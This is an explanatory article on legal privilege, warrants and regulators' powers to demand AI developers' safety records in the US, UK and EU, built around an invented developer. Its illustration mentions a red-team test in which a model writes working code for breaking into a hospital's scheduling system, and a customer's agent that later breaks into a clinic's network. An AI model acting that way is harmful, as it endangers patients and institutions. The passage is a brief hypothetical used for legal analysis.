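# Legal privilege and judicial warrants as limits on regulators' access to confidential records, including AI developers' safety records

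## How regulators obtain a company's records, and what can limit them

Legal professional privilege and judicial warrants are two long-standing limits on what public authorities can learn from a company's internal files. Privilege is the right to withhold confidential communications with a lawyer from courts and authorities. In the United States it has two parts: attorney-client privilege, and work-product protection for material that a company or its lawyers prepare because of litigation. A warrant is the usual form of prior authorisation, which is approval of a search by a judge or other independent body before officials carry it out. Where the law requires no prior approval, a court may still examine the search or demand for records afterwards (later review).

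Both limits now matter to AI developers because regulators have begun to ask for their safety records, which include evaluation results, incident reports, risk assessments and internal discussion of these. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that in October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each about security incidents and safeguards.

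The protection a company gets from legal privilege or a warrant requirement depends on how the regulator seeks the record and on the company's reason for withholding it.

### Five routes to a record

The mildest route is a voluntary request, which a company can refuse without penalty. The regulator may then try something stronger; under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonadjudicative Procedures* (2023), the FTC turns to compulsory process whenever the public interest warrants it. The EU's AI Act, as amended in July 2026, has a formal version of the voluntary request, called a simple request. It is sent by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises, among other things, AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model. According to the amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Office must tell the company that answering is voluntary. A company that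 answers falsely risks a fine.

Volunteering documents has other drawbacks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs proceedings that can end in fines for model developers, treats anyone who volunteers a document as agreeing that the accused company may get access to it under confidentiality terms. A company that volunteers a privileged document may also lose the privilege, which lawyers call waiver.

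A reporting duty requires a company to tell regulators, without being asked, about events that the legislature has specified in advance. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act, shows the deadlines for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It may not alter the system in a way that could spoil a later inquiry into the causes before informing the authorities. Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task and be built into many systems) must document their adversarial testing and report serious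 incidents without undue delay. Curi reported that the US administration announced an industry-wide mandate in October 2026 requiring AI companies to report incidents immediately.

Under a reporting duty, a company has no demand to object to. If it thinks an event falls outside the duty, it can decline to report it but risks a fine later. For a developer of general-purpose models, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. US merger law has a similar effect without imposing a duty to respond. The FTC (2025) says in a memo on its own powers that merging companies need not answer its "second request" for documents, but they may not close the deal until they do.

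A regulator can next make a compulsory request, a binding written demand such as a subpoena. These requests are routine at the FTC, which issues more than one civil investigative demand a day on average, according to *CIDs and Robinson-Patman Act Investigations* (Snyder, 2024). Such a demand can call for documents, physical objects, testimony and written answers to questions. No judge takes part in issuing it. The commissioners pass a resolution authorising compulsory process, and any one of them can then sign the demand.

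The recipient of an FTC demand can object, but mostly to the agency itself. It must meet FTC staff within 14 days, or by the deadline for a formal objection if that comes first, and the Commission will normally consider only the points raised at that meeting. The recipient can then petition to limit or quash the demand, but the full Commission, which authorised the demand, rules on the petition. The National Law Review's *FTC CIDs, Motions to Quash and Properly Preserving Objections* warns that such petitions rarely succeed and usually make public an investigation that might otherwise have stayed confidential. However, a company that does not petition in time can lose its objections altogether. A magistrate judge's recommendation published by the FTC found that Complete Merchant Solutions had waived every objection this way.

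A company that loses before the Commission cannot simply take the dispute to court. *Federal Trade Commission's Opposition to Fully Accountable, LLC's Petition to Enforce* (2019) states that a recipient may not challenge a demand before the agency seeks to enforce it. That is one side's brief, though it cites the Supreme Court and most federal courts of appeals. The company can only withhold its documents and wait for the FTC to sue. The judge then applies a fairly lenient test. When Church & Dwight, the maker of Trojan condoms, objected to handing over pages that also dealt with toothpaste and cat litter, the district court found the material "reasonably relevant" and the request not "unduly burdensome", and enforced it, according to the opinion on FindLaw. Defying that court order is contempt. Penalties come sooner under another FTC instrument, the order to file a special report, where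 they accrue for each day of default starting 30 days after a notice.

The recipient of a Justice Department antitrust demand can petition for an order changing or cancelling it, and the time for compliance stops running while the petition is pending, according to the statute as reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 1314*.

An American company can refuse a request for records and make the agency go to a judge, but a European one that refuses risks a fine before a judge decides whether it was entitled to refuse. The European Commission's *Article 91* page describes its power to request a model developer's safety documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance. Ignoring the request can itself lead to the 3% fine. Before imposing the fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel,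 reduce or increase the fine.

The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, where it may examine and copy data on any medium, question staff and seal rooms. It orders inspections itself, but must also apply for a judge's permission where national law requires it. A company that resists may face police enforcement and penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of resistance. In the United States, inspectors usually need an administrative warrant if the owner objects, except in a few closely regulated industries, according to Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases*. Outside those industries, an owner can therefore usually refuse entry at first and lose little beyond time. The FTC can order a company to open its files to examiners, but not when it is investigating unfair or deceptive practices, as it is doing with the AI developers.

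Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, a criminal search warrant requires probable cause, a sworn statement, and a description of the place to be searched and the things to be seized. The judge normally hears only from the investigators before deciding whether to issue it. The company learns of the warrant when officers arrive, has no right to refuse the search, and can object only after the files have been taken. The purpose of a search can determine whether officials need a criminal warrant or an administrative one. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the Supreme Court held that officials looking for the cause of a fire could enter on an administrative warrant, but needed a criminal one once they had probable cause to believe it was arson and wanted more evidence for a prosecution.

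The more coercive routes thus tend to involve a judge earlier and give the company less chance to respond beforehand. They also change who sorts the files. When a company receives a written demand, its lawyers first read all the records and remove what they believe the law protects. A rule of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires the company to list the withheld items in a schedule signed by the person submitting it and by the lawyer claiming the protection. In a search, officials may take a whole server before anyone has separated the lawyers' letters from the other files.

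### Five grounds for keeping a record back

Companies often run together five separate grounds for withholding a record, and only some of them are reasons to refuse a regulator.

Privilege is the strongest limit on a regulator's demand for records because it can defeat the demand outright. The FTC's rules let a recipient withhold material with "protected status", meaning material covered by a privilege, work-product protection or a statutory exemption. Confidentiality is not on that list, and it does not by itself make a record privileged. A privileged record must be confidential, but it must also have the right connection to legal advice or litigation, and stamping a test log "privileged and confidential" does not create that connection.

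Trade secrecy protects commercially valuable information from rivals, but it seldom stops a regulator. Under the Commission's implementing regulation, a developer may have to provide access to its source code and model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), up to the full access its own employees have. The Commission considers business secrets afterwards, when it decides what others may see. The closest thing to an exception is for high-risk systems, whose source code an authority may see only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

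Personal privacy belongs to individuals, who in an AI developer's files are often outsiders, such as users whose conversations ended up in an incident report. Personal privacy tends to limit how much an authority takes. The AI Act requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data and to delete it once they no longer need it. A company also has some privacy in its premises, though less than a person has at home.

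The right not to incriminate oneself is sometimes confused with legal privilege, partly because Americans call it a privilege too. It does little to protect corporate files. In the United States a corporation has no such right, and in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) the Supreme Court held that an employee who keeps company records cannot withhold them on the ground that producing them would incriminate him personally. EU law gives companies a narrow version of the right. Since *Orkem v Commission* (1989) the European Commission may not force a company to admit an infringement in its answers, but it can still demand existing documents.

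A company cannot withhold a document on the ground that the agency must keep it secret. That duty starts only once the agency has the document, so it can only limit who else sees it. The statute on GovInfo, the US government's publishing site, bars the FTC from publishing trade secrets or commercial information that is "privileged or confidential", which treats privilege and confidentiality as different things. The same provision lets the FTC share such material with federal and state law enforcement.

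### An invented developer and its five records

An illustration helps to keep these grounds apart. Fennick AI is an invented company that builds a general-purpose model and sells access to it. During testing before release, a tester gets the model to write working code for breaking into a hospital's scheduling system. Fennick releases the model with a fix. Two months later a customer's software agent, running on that model, breaks into a clinic's network. Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic want to know what Fennick knew and when. Its files hold five records:

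1. The red-team transcript: the tester's prompts and the model's answers, saved automatically. (Red-teaming is deliberately trying to make a model fail or do harm.)
2. An email from an engineer to Fennick's in-house counsel, asking whether the company must report the finding.
3. A memo from an outside lawyer on Fennick's reporting duties and its exposure to lawsuits.
4. An incident report on the clinic break-in by a security consultant whom Fennick's counsel commissioned.
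5. A chat in which four researchers argue about delaying the release, one of them strongly in favour.

All five records are confidential, but that alone doesn't entitle Fennick to withhold them. The transcript contains no legal advice, and Fennick's best argument about it is trade secrecy, which affects who else sees it more than whether the regulator does. If the model is one of the most capable, the AI Act also requires Fennick to document tests of this kind. The chat may be the most damaging of the five, but that is not a ground for withholding it. Fennick would probably claim privilege for the email, the memo and the consultant's report. The memo is the safest claim. The claim for the email depends on the country, because European and American law treat in-house lawyers differently. The consultant's report is the hardest claim to make, since a company might have commissioned much the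 same report for engineering reasons, without expecting a lawsuit.

### Three tests of a safeguard

A safeguard is adequate if it keeps protected material from investigators, the regulator can still get the facts, and any failures are found and repaired.

For Fennick, a safeguard fails on protection if an investigator reads the outside lawyer's memo while looking for the transcript. Even if a court later keeps the memo out of evidence, the investigator still knows the lawyer's view of the weak points. A safeguard fails on access to the facts if the transcript is withheld because someone copied a lawyer in. Properly applied, privilege should not have that effect, because it covers what Fennick told its lawyer and the regulator can still ask what the model did. The two tests conflict, since a rule that shielded every document a lawyer had handled would do well on protection and badly on access.

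Correcting errors is the easiest part to neglect, because both kinds of error are hard to detect. A regulator cannot easily tell that a withheld report was ordinary engineering work, and a company may never learn that an investigator opened a privileged memo. Correction therefore requires an independent reviewer with records to check against and the power to fix errors. Public disputes would reveal some of these errors, but Snyder notes that disputes over compliance with FTC demands rarely become public.

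## What legal privilege covers in common-law countries

In common-law countries, which include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, much of the law comes from judges' past decisions. Attorney-client privilege in the United States covers confidential communications between client and lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The other countries call this advice privilege, and their counterpart to American work-product protection is litigation privilege. A company that withholds a record has to show that the record meets every element of one kind of privilege or the other.

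### Advice privilege

Advice privilege protects only communications, which can be letters, emails, conversations, or documents that record a conversation or that their author meant to send. Server logs are not communications, so advice privilege does not protect them.

The communication must be confidential, and the adviser must be a lawyer. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court refused to extend the privilege to tax advice from accountants, even though accountants often advise on the same law as solicitors. A safety consultant's advice to a company on what a regulation requires is not covered either. In-house lawyers count as lawyers for this purpose in common-law countries, but not under the European Union's competition rules.

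The lawyer must also be acting as a lawyer. *SFO v. ENRC* (2018) arose from an investigation by the UK's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) into the mining group ENRC. Two of the disputed emails involved Beat Ehrensberger, a lawyer who was then ENRC's head of mergers and acquisitions. The trial judge held that he had been working as a "man of business", so the emails were not privileged even if they contained legal advice. The Court of Appeal agreed.

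Finally, the purpose must be legal advice, which English judges read broadly to include advice on what a client should sensibly do given the law, and routine updates that keep a lawyer informed enough to advise. In *ENRC* the judges doubted that advice privilege needed any stricter test of purpose, but in *Jet2.com* (2020) the same court required legal advice to be the dominant purpose. If a manager emails a lawyer and five colleagues mainly to collect the colleagues' commercial opinions, the email is not privileged. Australia's High Court had adopted a dominant-purpose test in 1999.

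### Who the client is inside a company

A company can only speak through people, so courts must decide whose words count as the client's. American federal courts and English courts have given different answers.

The American answer comes from the US Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In 1976 accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of the drug manufacturer Upjohn had paid foreign officials to win business. Upjohn's general counsel and outside lawyers sent a questionnaire to managers abroad, then interviewed them and about 33 other employees. After Upjohn disclosed some of the payments, the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), issued a summons for the questionnaires and interview notes.

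An appeals court had held that the privilege covered only the "control group", the senior people who would act on the lawyers' advice. The Supreme Court rejected that test because junior and middle-ranking employees can also cause a company serious legal trouble, and they are often the ones who know what happened. Under the control-group test, a lawyer's interviews with those employees could become evidence for the other side, while confidential interviews with executives could reveal little.

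The judges in *Upjohn* declined to write a general rule and relied on the facts of the case. The employees had spoken to company lawyers on their superiors' instructions, about their own work, knowing that the company wanted legal advice, and the company had kept their answers confidential. Chief Justice Burger agreed with the result but wanted a clear standard, since companies need to know in advance which conversations are privileged. *Upjohn* binds only courts applying federal privilege law. Illinois still uses a control-group test, and in *Snider v. Superior Court* (2003) a California appeal court declined to follow *Upjohn* on state-law grounds.

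English law is closer to the test that the Supreme Court rejected. After the bank BCCI collapsed, the government set up an inquiry into its supervision. The Bank of England assigned three officials to deal with the inquiry and with the Bank's solicitors, Freshfields. BCCI's creditors and liquidators later sued the Bank and asked for papers that other employees had written. In *Three Rivers (No 5)* (2003), the Court of Appeal held that the three officials were the client. It treated information from other employees like information from an outsider, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's summary, *Court of Appeal overturns legal advice privilege decision* (2003). Advice privilege did not cover even the papers that other employees wrote for Freshfields and Freshfields received.

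In *ENRC* the Court of Appeal read *Three Rivers* to mean that advice privilege covers an employee's communications with the company's lawyers only if the company has tasked that employee with seeking and receiving legal advice. The judges disliked this rule because it protects large companies less than small ones. The directors of a small firm usually know the facts and can tell the lawyer themselves, but those of a multinational usually don't. The judges also noted that courts in Singapore and Hong Kong had taken a wider view. They would have departed from *Three Rivers* if they could, but held that only the Supreme Court could overrule it.

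### Litigation privilege and work product

Advice privilege does not cover the conversations lawyers have with non-client witnesses when preparing a case. In the United States, protection for these conversations dates from the Supreme Court's decision in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947). The case arose after a tug sank in the Delaware River in 1943 and five of its nine crew drowned. Three days later, the owners hired a lawyer, who took statements from the survivors. When the family of one of the dead men sued, their lawyer demanded copies of the written statements and an account of any oral ones. The trial court ordered the owners and their lawyer to comply, and ordered them imprisoned until they did.

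The Supreme Court sided with the lawyer. The judges reasoned that if opponents could read a lawyer's files on demand, lawyers would write down much less, and clients would get worse advice and preparation.

Under the federal rule that grew out of *Hickman*, however, an opponent can obtain ordinary work product by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and could not get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship, for example because a witness has died. A lawyer's own impressions have much stronger protection. In *Upjohn* the IRS argued that it needed the lawyers' interview notes because the interviewees were scattered around the world, but the Supreme Court held that this was not enough. It did not decide whether any showing would be enough.

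English litigation privilege is harder to acquire, but a court does not weigh it against the opponent's need. The company must show that:

- litigation was under way or in reasonable contemplation when the document was created;
- conducting that litigation was the sole or dominant purpose of the document;
- the proceedings were adversarial, rather than an inquiry into what happened.

The Bank of England could not rely on litigation privilege in *Three Rivers* because the BCCI inquiry was not adversarial. A company under investigation by a regulator can also be unable to rely on it, since early fact-finding may not count as litigation.

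A central dispute in *ENRC* was when litigation privilege began. A whistle-blower alleged corruption in December 2010, and ENRC hired solicitors, who eventually made notes of about 184 interviews. The SFO wrote in August 2011 that it was not yet conducting a criminal investigation. The trial judge thought a prosecution was too remote at that stage for litigation privilege, partly because ENRC did not yet know what it would find. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It said that a company often cannot know whether it has committed an offence until it investigates, and that ENRC's own staff had been predicting a dawn raid since April 2011. It also counted legal work aimed at avoiding or settling a prosecution as litigation work. The court reasoned that if companies lost privilege by investigating before they went to the prosecutor, they might choose not to investigate.

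The dominant-purpose test matters most for safety records. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), a widow sought the railway's internal report on the accident that killed her husband. The railway wrote such reports after every accident, and it had prepared this one for two equally important purposes, improving safety and defending a claim. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the report was not privileged. In a 1984 case, judges held that insurers' reports on a suspicious fire were privileged, because the insurers wanted to know the cause only to decide whether to fight the claim. The Court of Appeal in *ENRC* treated the bribery investigation the same way. If an AI developer tests every model before release, its test records are much more like the railway's reports than the insurers'.

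### Facts and communications

In *Upjohn* the US Supreme Court adopted an earlier judge's explanation that a client need not reveal what he said to his lawyer, but cannot refuse to disclose a relevant fact merely because he also told the lawyer about it. Upjohn gave the IRS a list of the employees its lawyers had interviewed, and the agency had already questioned about 25 of them. Using the lawyers' notes would have been more convenient for the IRS, but the Court did not think convenience justified overriding the privilege.

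A company cannot make an existing record privileged by sending it to a lawyer. In *Sports Direct v Financial Reporting Council* (2020), the English Court of Appeal held that attaching unprivileged documents to a privileged email did not make them privileged.

Courts rely mainly on this distinction to answer the worry that privilege hides wrongdoing. The appeals court in *Upjohn* had feared a broad "zone of silence" around corporate affairs. In *Hickman*, the lawyer for the dead seaman's family argued that a company with a large legal staff could throw a "dark veil of secrecy" over an accident. The Supreme Court replied that the family could question the owners in writing and talk to the survivors directly, and that the survivors had already testified at a public hearing.

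Questioning witnesses directly worked well for a sinking with known survivors. It works less well where only the company can identify the witnesses, or where employees have left or forgotten what happened. It is also of limited help when the regulator needs to know what the company understood at the time. An investigator can ask an engineer what she knew about a flaw in March, but can't read the email in which she explained it to counsel that month.

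### Whether a regulator's powers override privilege

Statutes often let a regulator demand "any documents" relevant to an investigation. The highest courts of the UK, Australia and Canada have all refused to read this wording literally, which would include letters from lawyers.

The leading English case is the House of Lords' *R (Morgan Grenfell & Company Ltd) v Special Commissioner of Income Tax* (2002). The bank Morgan Grenfell had sold a tax-avoidance scheme to clients including Tesco. It fully explained to the tax authority how the scheme worked, but an inspector also wanted the legal advice on whether the scheme would succeed. The statute let him demand documents that might contain information relevant to a tax liability, and two lower courts held that this included legal advice.

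The House of Lords reversed them. Lord Hoffmann called privilege "a fundamental human right long established in the common law", and held that a statute removes such a right only by express words or by necessary implication. He had defended this rule on democratic grounds in *Simms* (1999), reasoning that when a legislature uses general words, its members may not notice that they are voting away a basic right.

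The government's best argument was that the statute expressly protected privileged papers held by a lawyer, and so by implication left the client's own copies unprotected. Mondaq's *Investigations legal professional privilege* explains that the judges thought it would be irrational to protect a letter in the solicitor's filing cabinet but not the same letter in the client's. A statute overrides privilege by necessary implication only if it cannot sensibly mean anything else. It is not enough that Parliament might reasonably have wanted that result. Parliament can still override privilege, but CMS's *House of Lords reject Inland Revenue's claim to legally privileged documents* notes that it must do so unambiguously and compatibly with human rights law.

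Six months later, the High Court of Australia's *The Daniels Corporation International Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2002) reached the same conclusion about a competition regulator. A lower court had ruled in 2001 that the regulator's notices overrode privilege. The High Court declared that the power to issue them "does not require the production of documents to which legal professional privilege attaches".

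In *Blood Tribe* (2008), Canada's Supreme Court held that the federal Privacy Commissioner could not compel an employer to produce solicitor-client communications, even just to check that they were privileged. A dismissed employee had complained that the employer would not show her all her personal information, and the Commissioner had ordered it to hand over the withheld records. The statute gave the Commissioner the same power to compel evidence as a superior court, but the Court held that these general words did not reach privileged communications. It reasoned that a judge should do the checking because the Commissioner was an investigator who might later take the employer to court.

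*University of Calgary* (2016) concerned a statute with more specific wording. Alberta's privacy law required public bodies to produce records despite "any privilege of the law of evidence". Most of the judges held that even this was not clear enough to override solicitor-client privilege. They reasoned that the privilege had grown from a rule about courtroom evidence into a substantive right, so a phrase about evidence did not plainly include it. Justice Cromwell thought the legislature had been clear, although he agreed that the university should win on other grounds. He had a point, since it's hard to see what else the legislators had in mind.

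The US Supreme Court began from a similar presumption in *Upjohn*. A tax summons remains subject to the traditional privileges, and the Court found no sign that Congress meant to exclude work-product protection.

In 2018, an English High Court judge decided that giving privileged papers to a regulator for a confidential investigation either did not infringe the privilege or infringed it only technically. The case arose when the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the UK, demanded documents from Sports Direct, a sportswear retailer, while investigating the company's audit. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 2020. Legal Futures' *No special rules allowing regulators to override LPP* reports that Lady Justice Rose found no principle exempting disclosure to regulators from privilege, and that the regulations expressly preserved privilege. The Financial Reporting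 Council (2020) acknowledged that the ruling applied whether the privilege belonged to the auditor under investigation or to the company it had audited. Mondaq's *UK Court of Appeal finds that privilege affords protection against regulators' requests* reports that privilege still does not cover communications made for a criminal purpose, and that Parliament can override it by statute.

The objection to privilege is that regulators lose relevant evidence, and the judges do not deny it. In a later *Three Rivers* appeal, Lord Scott accepted that courts will sometimes have to decide cases without relevant material. He thought this was justified because clients who feared disclosure would tell their lawyers less.

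In *Upjohn* the judges went further and argued that the regulator loses nothing, because without privilege the employees would never have filled in the questionnaires. This is persuasive for a document that exists only because the company expected it to stay private, but it fails for one the company would have written anyway, which is why the purpose tests matter. The government argued that fear of liability is enough to make companies consult lawyers. The judges answered that without privilege companies might still investigate, but less thoroughly. They cited no evidence on how much less, and the strength of the case for corporate privilege depends on that.

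Under the express-words rule, legislators decide whether to override privilege, and they sometimes do. In 2004 Australia's parliament passed a statute removing privilege from certain material about James Hardie, a maker of asbestos products, so that investigators could use the material.

### Waiver and leaks

Privilege belongs to the client, and when the client is a company, whoever controls it at the time exercises the privilege. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985), the US Supreme Court let a bankruptcy trustee waive privilege over the former managers' conversations with the company's lawyer. An employee who emailed the company's lawyer cannot normally stop the company from disclosing the email.

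Volunteering a document to any outsider, including a regulator, usually waives advice privilege. A company generally loses work-product protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or to someone likely to pass it on. A company can also waive privilege by relying on the advice. If it defends a failure to report an incident by saying that its lawyers thought no report was due, it will probably have to produce what they wrote. Some companies negotiate a limited waiver before sharing privileged papers with a regulator, but Rogers warns in *Privileged material not compellable by regulator* that a carelessly drafted agreement can destroy the protection.

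Disclosing documents under compulsion may not waive privilege. While the *Daniels* appeal was pending, another company produced documents to the Australian competition regulator without seeking an injunction. The Federal Court of Australia later held that it had not waived privilege, because it had not acted voluntarily. Accidental disclosure often does not waive privilege either. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502, a company that accidentally discloses documents to a US federal agency keeps its privilege if it took reasonable precautions and acted promptly to correct the error.

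After a leak, a regulator may already have the document and not need to demand it. Someone stole files from Appleby, a law firm in Bermuda, and passed them to journalists, who published stories from them as the Paradise Papers. The files included Appleby's advice on restructuring the Australian business of Glencore, a mining company, and the Australian tax office obtained a copy. Glencore asked the High Court of Australia to order the tax office to return the documents and not use them.

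In *Glencore International AG v Commissioner of Taxation* (2019), the court accepted that the documents were privileged but refused to stop the tax commissioner from using them. The judges held that privilege is an immunity from being forced to produce a document, and gives the owner no right to sue someone who already has it. The usual remedy would have been a claim for breach of confidence, but Glencore did not bring one because the papers were already public.

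English courts have long admitted privileged documents that the other side obtained, even improperly, though the owner can seek an injunction for breach of confidence if it acts in time. American courts are generally more willing to protect stolen privileged documents if the owner took reasonable care to keep them confidential. Even a company's strongest privilege claim may therefore depend on its computer security. An Australian regulator that receives a leaked legal memo may be free to use it.

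### Fennick's five records

**The red-team transcript** is not privileged in any of these countries, and sending a copy to a lawyer would not change that.

Protection for **the engineer's email** to in-house counsel varies the most between countries. In an American federal case it is probably privileged, because an employee was asking the company's lawyer a legal question about her own work, though the case is slightly weaker than *Upjohn* if nobody had told her to ask. In England, *Three Rivers (No 5)* probably leaves the email unprotected unless Fennick had made it her job to get legal advice. Litigation privilege is unlikely to help if she wrote before the clinic break-in, when Fennick had no particular reason to expect a lawsuit. In either country, investigators can still ask her what the tester found.

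The outside lawyer's memo is privileged everywhere, including any advice on how Fennick should handle its legal risks. Fennick could lose that protection by forwarding the memo to a customer or by citing it to justify not reporting.

**The consultant's report** falls outside English advice privilege because the consultant is an outsider and not a lawyer. Fennick would have to argue that it commissioned the report mainly because it expected litigation. It could plausibly have expected litigation, since the clinic may well sue. But an English court could refuse privilege, as in the railway case, if Fennick needed the report just as much for repairs or to meet an incident-reporting duty.

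**The researchers' chat** is not privileged, and adding a lawyer to the channel would not make it so. However, if a researcher had repeated counsel's advice about the release date, Fennick could probably redact that message but would have to produce the rest.

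## Which lawyers' communications are protected in Europe

In the common-law countries, Fennick's best-protected record is the memo from its outside lawyer. If the European Commission asks for the same memo, whether it is protected depends on where that lawyer is admitted to practise. EU law has its own version of privilege, which covers fewer lawyers than the common law's. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, developed it in competition cases.

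### The two conditions in *AM & S*

The EU rule dates from *AM & S Europe Limited v Commission of the European Communities* (1982). In 1979, during an investigation, the Commission ordered AM & S, a mining and smelting company based in the UK, to produce documents that the company regarded as privileged. AM & S offered the inspectors a description and a partial view of the documents. The Commission replied that this did not let its inspectors verify effectively what the documents were. France supported the Commission, arguing that Community law did not yet protect lawyers' letters at all.

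The regulation then in force let the Commission examine "business records". The Court held that this included letters to and from lawyers if they concerned the company's market activities. It then looked for a limit in the laws of the member states and found that they shared two conditions for protecting such letters. The communication must serve the client's rights of defence and come from an independent lawyer, meaning one the client does not employ.

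The first condition covers everything that lawyer and client write to each other after the Commission opens proceedings, and it can also cover earlier letters on the same subject. Almost all of AM & S's letters concerned legal opinions from 1972 and 1973, when the UK was joining the Community and the company wanted to avoid a conflict with the competition rules. The Court protected them even though the Commission's order came some six years later, so ordinary advice on staying within the law can qualify.

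The second condition also requires the lawyer to be entitled to practise in a member state, because the Court tied the protection to a directive under which member states recognise one another's lawyers. The Commission now applies the rule to lawyers qualified anywhere in the European Economic Area (EEA), which adds Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The Court's reasoning does not depend on the client's nationality.

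A company that withholds a letter must show that the letter meets the conditions for protection, but need not reveal its contents. If the Commission is not satisfied, it can order the company to produce the letter and fine it for refusing. The company can challenge the order in the EU courts, but must obey it in the meantime unless they suspend it.

### Why *Akzo* excludes in-house lawyers

In February 2003 Commission officials, with help from the British competition authority, searched the offices of Akzo Nobel Chemicals and Akcros Chemicals near Manchester. They copied two emails between Akcros's general manager and Mr S., a member of the Dutch bar who worked in Akzo's legal department. According to the companies, his contract obliged Akzo to respect his professional independence. The head of the inspection team read the emails, decided they were definitely not privileged, and put copies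 in the file without first sealing them in an envelope.

The Commission said the emails were trivial. One asked for comments on a draft letter and the other contained changes of wording, and the Commission did not use either when it fined the companies in the cartel in 2009. In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals & Akcros Chemicals v Commission* (2010), the Court still let the case proceed, because a breach of privilege happens when an official seizes the document, even if the Commission never relies on it, but it then ruled against the companies.

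The Court reasoned that a lawyer's independence depends partly on professional ethics and partly on not being the client's employee. An employee depends on the employer for a living and cannot ignore its commercial strategy. He may also have other jobs in the company. Mr S., for example, was also its coordinator for competition law. The Court concluded that an in-house lawyer is less able than an outside one to handle a conflict between professional duty and the client's aims. Dutch law might strengthen an in-house lawyer's position, but not enough to make it comparable to an outside lawyer's.

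Akzo also argued that the law had changed since 1982. The Court accepted that more countries now protected in-house advice, but a large number still did not, and Akzo conceded that there was no uniform trend.

Critics dispute the premise that in-house lawyers are less independent than outside lawyers. Goodwin (2025), an American law firm, points out that both answer to the same professional codes and disciplinary bodies, and that outside lawyers face economic pressure too. A partner whose firm earns a third of its income from one client has good reason to please it. The Court's distinction is real, since the partner can lose that client and still have a job while an in-house lawyer can't, but the rule treats this difference of degree as absolute.

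Since 2004, businesses have mostly had to judge for themselves whether they comply with EU competition law. According to Hogan Lovells, companies and their advisers told the Commission that in-house lawyers now act as "guardians of compliance", and that denying them privilege discourages candid assessments of risk. Akzo had made a similar argument, and the Court answered that anyone who consults a lawyer must accept the restrictions on that lawyer's profession, including the rules on privilege. That answer is close to circular, since the case was about what those rules should be.

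The disagreement is about the purpose of privilege. Common-law judges justify it mainly by the client's candour. A client may be as candid with an employed lawyer as with an outside one, so *Akzo*'s exclusion of in-house lawyers is hard to defend on that basis. In *AM & S* the Court described the lawyer as a collaborator in the administration of justice and treated confidentiality as part of that role, which makes it natural to require that the lawyer be independent.

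### What this means for an American developer

Advice to an American developer from its in-house counsel is unprotected under *Akzo*, wherever counsel is admitted to practise. Advice from a New York law firm is also unprotected under *AM & S*, unless the lawyer who gives it is qualified in the EEA.

Kokott (2010) gives the fullest defence of excluding lawyers without an EEA qualification, in *Akzo Nobel Chemicals Ltd and Akcros Chemicals Ltd v European Commission*. She was the advocate general in the case, an independent adviser who proposes a solution to the Court. An association of company lawyers had asked for privilege to cover in-house lawyers admitted outside the EU. Kokott replied that the EU generally has no adequate basis for recognising the qualifications and ethical duties of lawyers from other countries. Some of those countries might lack an established rule of law, and she did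 not think that the Commission or the courts should have to investigate each one. That is a good reason to have a simple rule, though it gives little reason to doubt lawyers from New York. Since the UK left the EU, the rule has also excluded English solicitors with no EEA qualification.

Although *AM & S* and *Akzo* are competition cases and the AI Act does not mention privilege, they are the obvious starting point for the Commission if it asks Fennick for its files. Under them, the engineer's email to in-house counsel would be unprotected, though it is probably privileged in an American federal case. The outside lawyer's memo would be protected if a lawyer in Paris wrote it, but probably not if a lawyer in San Francisco did. Fennick's obvious precaution is to get advice on European law from an outside lawyer qualified in the EEA.

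Privilege can also cover some internal papers. In *Hilti* (1990), the EU's lower court extended it to internal notes that only report what an outside lawyer advised. In its 2007 *Akzo* judgment, the same court accepted that privilege could cover papers a company draws up exclusively to get an outside lawyer's advice. The engineer's email might qualify if she had written it for that purpose alone.

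If the Commission demands the email, Fennick should object before producing it, to make it harder for an American plaintiff to argue that Fennick waived privilege.

### The human-rights basis

Human rights case law protects lawyers' files more broadly. It is based on the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, including all EU members. Article 8 protects private life, the home and correspondence.

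In *Niemietz v Germany* (1992), officials searched a Freiburg lawyer's office to identify the author of a letter that put pressure on a judge. They went through four cabinets of client data and six individual files and found nothing useful. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the German government's argument that Article 8 did not cover a place of work, partly because people's working lives are hard to separate from their private lives. It found a violation because the warrant was broadly worded, no independent observer was present, and the search intruded on professional secrecy more than its purpose justified. The judges added that such intrusions can affect the administration of justice, and so the right to a fair trial.

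*Michaud v France* (2012) concerned a duty on French lawyers to report clients they suspected of money laundering. The Court held that Article 8 gives exchanges between lawyers and clients "strengthened protection", but it upheld the duty. France had exempted lawyers' work on court proceedings and, in general, their legal advice. Lawyers also sent their reports to the head of their bar, who checked them before passing anything to the authorities.

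Article 7 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a matching right, and EU judges must treat the Convention as the minimum level of protection. In *Orde van Vlaamse Balies and Others* (2022), Belgian lawyers challenged an EU directive that required anyone who helped design a cross-border tax scheme to report it to the tax authorities. Countries could exempt lawyers from reporting, but an exempt lawyer had to tell the other advisers involved that the duty now fell on them.

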